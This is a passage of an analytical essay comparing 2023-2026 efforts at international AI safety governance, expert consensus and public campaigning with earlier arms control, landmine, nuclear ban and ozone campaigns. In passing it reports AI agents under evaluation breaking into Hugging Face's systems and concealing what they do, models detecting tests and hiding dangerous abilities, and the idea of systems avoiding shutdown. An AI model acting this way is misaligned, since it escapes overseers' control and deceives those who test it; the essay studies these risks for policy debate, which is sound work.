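Some historians think the debate over scientists and protesters overlooks the superpowers' own interests. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 as tools with which the superpowers contained threats to their dominance. Building on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, he explains the test ban largely by concerns about Germany. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, which would be much harder to build without open-air tests. In return for restraint, West Germany got American protection and an undisturbed West Berlin. Kennedy also wanted to stop China. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he told Harriman to ask whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme.

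The treaties required only modest military sacrifices, which supports this view. McNamara told the Senate that the test ban could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. The 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers but left both sides free to improve their weapons, and the technological competition continued for years.

But the desire to stop other countries from getting the bomb does not explain the 1963 treaty's terms very well. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would stop them, since a new nuclear power could test underground, and China exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing. The treaty was, however, nearly ideal as a measure against fallout. The superpowers' interests explain why both leaders wanted an agreement in 1963, but public fear of fallout better explains why American governments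 had been proposing a ban on atmospheric tests, rather than some other measure, since 1959.

The argument from state interest is weakest on missile defence. It takes a government's aims as given, but Kosygin had thought defences were good for his country, and his successors at the negotiating table in effect agreed that they were not worth having. If Adler is even partly right, the experts changed what the Soviet government took its interest to be, as Haas's theory predicts, even though the two sides were enemies.

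State interest limited what experts and protesters could achieve. They helped the superpowers give up atmospheric tests, national missile defences and one class of missile, but each side kept more than enough weapons to destroy the other. Neither group persuaded either superpower to stop developing nuclear weapons, which is closer to what a pause would require of AI companies and the governments behind them.

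### Treaties without the great powers

After the Cold War, campaigners tried writing the treaty first and leaving the reluctant powers to join later. In 1992 six organisations that worked with war victims or on human rights started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The founders were mostly professional campaign groups, but hundreds of other groups later joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose surgeons treated the wounded, also helped. Photographs of people who had lost their legs made the harm from mines visible to the public, as thinning trees had done for acid rain.

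Talks on landmines under an existing convention on conventional weapons worked by consensus, which let any military power block a ban, and in 1996 they produced only weak restrictions. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The final negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in South Korea, did not get one, and stayed out, but 122 countries signed.

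Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. The Mine Ban Treaty still achieved a good deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States, without joining, used almost none for decades after 1991. Mines were cheap weapons of limited military value, and most of the countries that signed did not expect to fight a war that would require them. That expectation changed for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which Russia laid mines on a huge scale. The five countries announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

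Campaigners for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the same plan against a much more important weapon. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons grew out of an international federation of doctors and began in 2007. It worked with willing governments to shift the discussion from military strategy to what the bombs do to people. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that forbids its members to develop, test, possess or use nuclear weapons, and it took effect in January 2021. The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, as the landmine campaign had 20 years earlier.

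None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither have their NATO allies, so it binds only states without nuclear weapons. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually attach a stigma to nuclear weapons, as happened to some extent with landmines, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. But the treaty has no trade measures like the Montreal Protocol's, so a nuclear power loses no market or supplier by refusing to sign.

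## AI experts and their attempts at consensus, 2023 to 2026

Scientists who warn about AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at the start, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize for work behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems. A few Chinese scientists signed too, among them Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The sentence included no cause, remedy or date, which helps explain why people who agreed on little else could sign it.

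Governments reacted within weeks. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit, and in November, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. This was quick compared with the response to acid rain, where a treaty without limits came twelve years after Svante Odén's article, but a declaration is much weaker than a treaty. The experts were not the only influence, since ChatGPT had brought AI wide press coverage six months before the statement, but no mass campaign had asked for the summit.

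In March 2023, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and thousands of others had made a more specific request. They called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but no company paused.

### A climate panel for AI

The Bletchley governments also commissioned a scientific assessment. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes how he came to chair its panel of experts from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, which was inspired by the IPCC. The first version, published in May 2024, recorded considerable doubt about the technology's future, as The Independent noted in *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. That month, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary promises to publish how they would judge severe risks and when they would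 hold a model back.

The full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025. Bommasani calls it the best synthesis of the evidence available. Drawing on it in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) write that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of human control over AI is, and that some believe it could end in human extinction.

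Less than two weeks later, Vice President J.D. Vance told the third summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity." The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. At Bletchley, Vance's predecessor, Kamala Harris, had spoken of threats to humanity as a whole. Scientific advisers had, if anything, become more worried in between. The American position changed because of an election, a cause that Peter Haas's theory of expert influence barely covers. More than 100 experts contributed to a second edition of the report in February 2026.

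### Chinese and Western scientists

From October 2023 a smaller group met privately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which resemble the Pugwash meetings of the Cold War. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were regular participants. At the first meeting, in England, they asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines for AI systems, including deceiving their developers, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. Participants at later meetings in Venice and Shanghai called for emergency agreements between governments and ways to verify that developers respect the limits.

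American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement resembles what the scientists had been urging, but nobody has shown that they brought it about. Even after sixty years, it is similarly hard to establish how much the Pugwash scientists influenced nuclear arms control.

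Chinese experts also publish through a body closer to their government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led the study *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. The contributors came mostly from Chinese universities, companies and state media. The study proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, criticises "technological blockades", its term for measures such as the American controls on chip exports, and praises Beijing's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, so the study is not purely Chinese, but its position on these points is hard to distinguish from official policy.

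### Red lines and a prohibition

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including ten Nobel laureates, Hinton, Bengio and a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but left the choice of lines to them. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and self-replicating systems, as well as mass surveillance and the impersonation of human beings.

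Within days the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published a month after the call, went further. The Future of Life Institute, a professional campaign group that had also organised the 2023 pause letter, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and more than 100,000 members of the public. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government adopted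 the ban.

The statement does not cover how to get a ban adopted, but its conditions for lifting one are scientific consensus and public support, the factors the two schools emphasize. It also relies heavily on scientific consensus, which the field has no accepted way of establishing.

### Singapore

Experts agree most widely about research. Singapore's government held a second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta worked on it with staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

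The contributors sorted research priorities into four areas. Three come from the first edition of 2025: assessing risks, building systems that are safe by design, and controlling them after release. The fourth, societal resilience, is new and means preparing hospitals, banks and other institutions for misuse that nobody prevented. By adding it, the contributors admitted that prevention is failing. They also newly emphasized models that can detect when someone is testing them and may hide dangerous abilities. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. One is that people must always be able to interrupt an agent.

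The contributors describe the document as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a statement of policy. They argue that sharing safety research helps every party and puts none at much of a competitive disadvantage. They are probably right, and that is also why rivals could sign. Governments were similarly willing to measure sulphur pollution together long before they agreed to reduce it.

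Their most useful point for policy is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". They are blunter about sexual images of children, where they say the science is fairly mature and progress is held back because companies have not adopted common standards. So the scientists themselves think that, for at least some dangers, a lack of science is not the main obstacle. This is close to PauseAI's complaint about the member of the European Parliament who believes her briefing and does nothing. Protest is not necessarily the missing incentive, though, since a liability law or a fine might work as well. The same contributors also say that researchers still lack adequate methods for controlling systems more capable than today's.

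Governments have not turned the Singapore priorities into any binding rule.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa became co-chairs.

Like the IPCC's findings, those of the UN's AI panel should inform policy without prescribing it. But governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings do not need approval from UN officials or member states. This removes one way for a few states to delay a report, but it may also leave governments less committed to the results. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global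 Governance* that such bodies wither when they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's first, came out in July 2026 and covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to act well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Governments discussed the report in Geneva a few days later at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to make rules.

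The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its newest brief on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination: an AI has a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three were now present together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel blamed neglected cybersecurity and, more seriously, training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said its uncertainty was no reason for reassurance.

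On the same day, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the 20. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution to set standards and verify compliance. By the next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

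The leaders must have drafted their call before they could read the published brief, so the brief itself probably did not prompt it. But they mentioned both AI systems that had recently got round safeguards and broken into real-world systems and the warnings of "leading scientists and executives". This looks much like the sequence Haas described, in which a shock breaks officials' habits and they turn to people who had already explained the danger.

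### Do AI experts share values?

Haas listed four things that members of an epistemic community share. The first is a conviction that gives them a reason to act. AI experts broadly agree that people should stay in control of AI and that it should not cause mass harm, but they disagree over which harms deserve attention first.

By 2023, AI experts were openly split over whether to focus on present harms or future catastrophes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written an influential critique of large language models, accused the pause letter of dwelling on imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. Researchers on the other side replied that both dangers are real and that one law can address both. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that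 reading about existential risk did not make participants care less about immediate harms. The participants were ordinary readers, though, and the quarrel among experts is partly over money and influence.

By 2026 experts were dealing with the split by including everyone's concerns. The red lines call listed both kinds of danger, the Singapore contributors covered image abuse as well as loss of control, and the UN panel has a co-chair from each side. In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that Bengio spoke of deceptive AI and catastrophic harm, and that Ressa said "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

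Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, so that harm seems to come from nowhere. He has a point about the definition, but his objection applies less well to the panel's September brief, which criticizes training methods. The two camps now sign the same documents, but a government with seven areas of concern to choose from may start with the easiest.

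### Do they agree about causes?

AI researchers have no evidence as firm as that of acid rain experts, who could trace sulphur from a chimney to a lake, or ozone chemists, who could write out the reaction that destroys ozone. They agree that AI capabilities are growing faster than the means of checking them, but disagree on whether the systems they now build could escape human control.

Hinton and Bengio think so. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, has called such fears preposterous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly through the economy, leaving time for ordinary safeguards.

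Surveys suggest that most AI researchers neither dismiss the risk of catastrophe nor consider it likely. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Only about one in seven of the researchers invited took part, and people have no track record of predicting such things, so the figures are better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how large the risk is.

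Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, suggests one reason for the disagreement. Respondents fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such arguments. Learning these arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read them.

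All of these surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in and most of the progress of 2026, so they probably understate today's concern. Events may be settling part of the dispute, since few researchers can still say that AI agents pursue unintended goals only in contrived experiments. Researchers can still disagree about how far the problem will grow.

### Do they share standards of evidence?

AI experts fall furthest short of Haas's definition in lacking an agreed way to judge evidence. Medicine has an accepted system for grading the strength of studies. Bommasani points out that even the International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed and relies on its authors to judge their quality. That is defensible in a field that moves faster than its journals, but it means that readers have to trust the authors' judgement as well as the studies.

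The main instrument is the evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help plan a cyberattack. Scholefield and colleagues report that specialists consider the method immature, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the score considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Experts also disagree about what the results mean. Righetti argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but that one that can may still be of little use to an amateur weapon-maker. He wants tests realistic enough that a bad result would convince anyone of the danger. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to prove that a model is safe before they build it. An ambiguous result would therefore allow a model under Righetti's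 approach but block it under Miotti and Wasil's.

Models that recognise tests make the problem worse because they may behave better when tested than in use, whereas measuring a lake's acidity does not change it.

### Do they want the same policy?

AI experts increasingly agree, at least in a narrow sense. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares plans that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in July 2026. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they differed over Washington's role. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported at the start of December that their three companies had since called for strict limits on the same day. Academic experts, company leaders and the governments of the September call now all favour independent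 tests.

AI experts disagree about who should be in charge. One proposal is a body led by Washington, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a UN-centred framework. Neither superpower is likely to accept the other's version.

Experts also disagree on where to set a limit. Most proposals for a treaty would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, which officials can estimate from the chips involved. Scholefield and colleagues found that Miotti and Wasil would start at 10²¹ operations and PauseAI at 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. Other proposals fell in between. European law also uses 10²⁵, and an order by Biden, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Experts generally accept that the figure would need frequent revision as training becomes more efficient. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, and negotiators have no equivalent of the critical load for deciding how much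 is too much.

Experts disagree most about a pause. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% of 475 respondents opposed halting research on human-level AI until scientists had a way to control it fully. The Statement on Superintelligence, published seven months later, concerned AI beyond human level, so a person could consistently oppose that halt and sign the statement. Unlike a list of signatures, though, a survey also counts people who disagree. In late 2026, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

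AI experts meet at most half of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. This need not rule out a treaty, since Reiner Grundmann argued that ozone scientists had no consensus in 1987 either, and governments still signed the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone negotiators had a single family of chemicals to cut and could argue about percentages, while AI negotiators would first have to decide what to measure.

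### Who pays the experts

Many of the best-informed AI experts work for the companies that a treaty would restrain, or hold shares in them, whereas atmospheric chemists did not work for DuPont. Much of the important evidence never leaves the AI companies. The steering committee for the Singapore Consensus included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers.

Critics suspect that company leaders talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would keep smaller rivals out. Others find the warnings credible because they go against the speaker's own interest. Both views can be true of the same person. Once American chemical firms faced limits themselves, they wanted foreign competitors bound too, and the ozone layer benefited. No AI company has yet faced a rule that would stop it from training a model it wants to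 train, so we don't know whether the companies would keep supporting one.

Professional campaign groups are also represented among the experts. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sat on the Singapore steering committee, and a representative of ControlAI contributed. Some academics remain independent, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, but few people both know the systems well and are independent of companies and campaigns. The same names, especially Bengio's, recur in nearly every document since 2023. The experts form a coherent network, but several statements by overlapping groups are weaker evidence of consensus than they appear.

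Bommasani proposes involving more researchers in forming a consensus through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He thought that others already produced and summarised evidence, but that nobody was forming a consensus. He argues that national summits are too political for this, as the contrast between Harris and Vance shows. He would begin with small pilots that borrow practices from the IPCC, such as recording dissent.

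He accepts that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money but thinks conflict-of-interest rules, like those it uses for reviewing papers, can manage this. That seems optimistic, because a whole conference cannot step aside from its sponsors the way a reviewer can leave one paper to a colleague. NeurIPS also lacks the standing the IPCC had because governments had asked for its answer. But NeurIPS has thousands of working researchers, and a vote or structured debate among them would show where the field stands far better than another open letter.

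Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani warned that parallel efforts could split a consensus instead of building one. There are now several such efforts, including the European Union's scientific panel for its AI law, which first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Ozone research had a similar problem until Robert Watson got the researchers to write a single assessment.

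### Paris and Bridgetown

Diplomats have so far produced declarations. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signers: six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research or policy groups, including Bengio's LawZero. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), from a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

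*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign. Nor did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. In September Donald Trump had gathered AI executives to sign his own agreement, which relied mainly on companies regulating themselves.

The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which the same sentence qualifies again with "as appropriate". Their firmest commitment is to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, but the Call does not specify how dangerous a model must be before they use these mechanisms. Signers also promised to comply strictly with standards set by national authorities, which requires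 little of a company whose government has set none. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to share warnings of serious incidents.

The Paris Call contains no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties. It is weaker than a framework convention because nobody has to ratify it. Its wording was also still unsettled. The Dutch text includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the text Ottawa published on the day omits the word.

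Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's closing document dealt mainly with investment in AI for poorer countries, whose representatives also wanted shared access to computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The 1990 London meeting on ozone responded to a comparable demand by creating a fund, and China and India then joined the treaty.

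Guterres has set a deadline, which the Paris Call did not, but a secretary-general cannot require any state to negotiate. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and the request will then pass to his successor. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, six months before the year runs out.

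## Public campaigns on AI, 2023 to 2026

### Three hundred people and 125 signatures

AI companies already talk a great deal to the governments that António Guterres asked for a global framework. Between late 2024 and late 2025 the industry held more than 530 documented meetings on AI policy with British ministers. At the department responsible for technology, its representatives outnumbered everyone else's by almost nine to one. These figures come from an assessment of the campaign group ControlAI that lgonza co-wrote. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, so they had a reason to stress the strength of the opposition. The imbalance is large enough that some bias in the counting would not eliminate it.

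PauseAI wants to supply the voters missing from those meetings. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on Discord, an online chat service. According to da Rui and Fournes, by mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers, and had run on less than 600,000 dollars in total. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew 300 people. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest to date, but it was a thousandth the size of the 1981 march in Bonn against American missiles.

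PauseAI has mostly obtained signatures and meetings. Its British branch wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. In the first half of 2026, PauseAI held its conference at the European Parliament and ran its first campaign across 12 national groups. It had no organised presence in Asia, which is a serious gap for a group that wants a treaty binding China, and it had only enough money to last until October.

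ControlAI, a professional campaign group, began with legislators instead of voters. In December 2024 it started writing to British parliamentarians it had never met and offering to brief them. It asks them to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and the rest from the devolved legislatures. About three staff did this work. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign.

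This result fits poorly with PauseAI's account, in which persuaded parliamentarians do nothing. ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to those emails. Each signature therefore took at least 1,000 emails, compared with roughly two meetings with a politician who was not yet a supporter.

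A politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting against a powerful industry, though. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI models to shut down in an emergency. Eleven members from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight older campaigns. The most successful at changing the law was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which from 2005 persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But according to the assessment, the campaigns that won a law or a referendum had also built support among voters.

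### Data centres, film studios and chatbots

Many more people have organised against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Residents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition ended a project after about 1,800 people signed it, six times as many as came to PauseAI's largest protest.

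Refusing permission for a data centre binds the developer only at that site, and the company can build elsewhere. The protests against the Sentinel missile sites were also local, but they weakened support for the whole programme. Data centre protests could have a similar effect if they made computing power scarce enough.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. AI leaders then called for slower development. A week later the British campaign strategist Chris Rose (2026) argued in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI* that governments should respond by halting data centre construction, because the companies were offering only voluntary steps with vague conditions. A halt would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train new models on the chips they already have, and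 they could build data centres abroad unless other countries did the same.

Local campaigns have also won bans on particular uses of AI. San Francisco passed its ban on facial recognition in May 2019. In January 2020, police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. Waging Nonviolence (2025) says his arrest led activists to force bans in cities such as San Francisco, but it can only have helped later campaigns. The article, by a researcher at Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, is more convincing when it calls such victories scattered and local.

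Unions have won enforceable rules on AI at work. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months, partly over AI, and the resulting contract stops studios from treating AI as a writer. It binds film companies but does not restrict what AI companies build.

Legislators have responded faster to parents. After families sued over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, and in 2025 California passed the first state law on AI companions. A Republican and a Democratic senator proposed banning such companions for children nationwide.

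Churches have so far offered more moral support than organisation. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter on Catholic teaching, to AI and human dignity. The petition *Sign If You Agree* names faith leaders, parents and workers among the creators of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which demands that human dignity and rights stay at the centre of AI development.

Some general campaign groups have taken up the call for a pause. In August 2026, after several break-ins by AI systems, WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) called on the European Union to lead work on a temporary pause until governments draft a global treaty. The group also wants stronger data protection and AI that serves people's wellbeing instead of investors' profits. Pull The Plug, a British group that called a national march in London for 5 December 2026, campaigns against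 misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, among other things. It demands regulation and democratic oversight but not a pause.

Professional campaign groups have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits cite the company leaders' own warnings and want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. If the nonprofits won, they would get a binding limit without a vote in any legislature.

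The Natural Resources Defense Council's ozone lawsuits are the obvious precedent for the AI suit, but they relied on a regulator's legal duty to act. General rules on business practices contain no such duty, so the AI suit is probably much harder to win. Still, the threat of a court order alone might make the companies want their foreign rivals bound too.

### Worried people and voters

Most people tell pollsters that AI worries them. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of respondents in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought AI would probably advance beyond human control. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A person can answer "somewhat likely" without living as though the danger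 were real, so the 53% is a better measure of unease than of belief.

Opinion seems to have hardened since then. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters, on balance, felt worse about AI than about the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of public warnings. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) describes a study by Devlin's institute at King's College London that found resistance to the rapid spread of chatbots and similar tools. In one survey, 89% of Britons wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and only 15% thought there was already enough regulation.

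Far fewer people rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, says that people's views on AI, which it calls largely protective, are increasingly shaping how they vote. Surveys of this kind tend to overstate how important AI is to people, because respondents who have just answered many questions about it are likely to call it important.

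Local elections show the effect of AI on voters more directly than federal races, where it is hard to separate from voters' other concerns. Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate for local office in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, won her primary in June 2026 after campaigning against a planned data centre worth 165 billion dollars. Her victory suggests that voters will act on a particular project in their county, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a candidate who promised a treaty on frontier AI.

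The AI industry is spending as though it can still change legislators' positions. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, had reported raising more than 75 million dollars by spring 2026 and claimed 140 million. The reported sum is about 125 times the money PauseAI had run on since 2023. Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to an opposing group.

State legislatures have done more than Congress. California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The Californian law requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect employees who speak out. The Illinois law, which passed nearly unanimously, added yearly independent audits. These duties are binding, but none of the three laws caps what a company may train or requires an independent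 evaluation before release. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. Encode, a youth-led professional campaign group, co-sponsored the state's 2025 law.

Public opinion had its clearest effect in defending state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht attributes the result to genuine grassroots opposition, which reached senators through Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison. That December, however, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and tied some federal funding to states dropping them.

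### What moves people to act

In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab calls the distance between concern and participation a "mobilization gap". In March 2026 the lab published a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

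The researchers turned the results into an index from 0 to 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score of any theme. The index must compare each theme with the strongest one, because a direct measure of willingness would reach 100 only if every reader were completely willing. Extinction therefore moved people far less than environmental harm did, but the index alone does not show how many people either theme moved.

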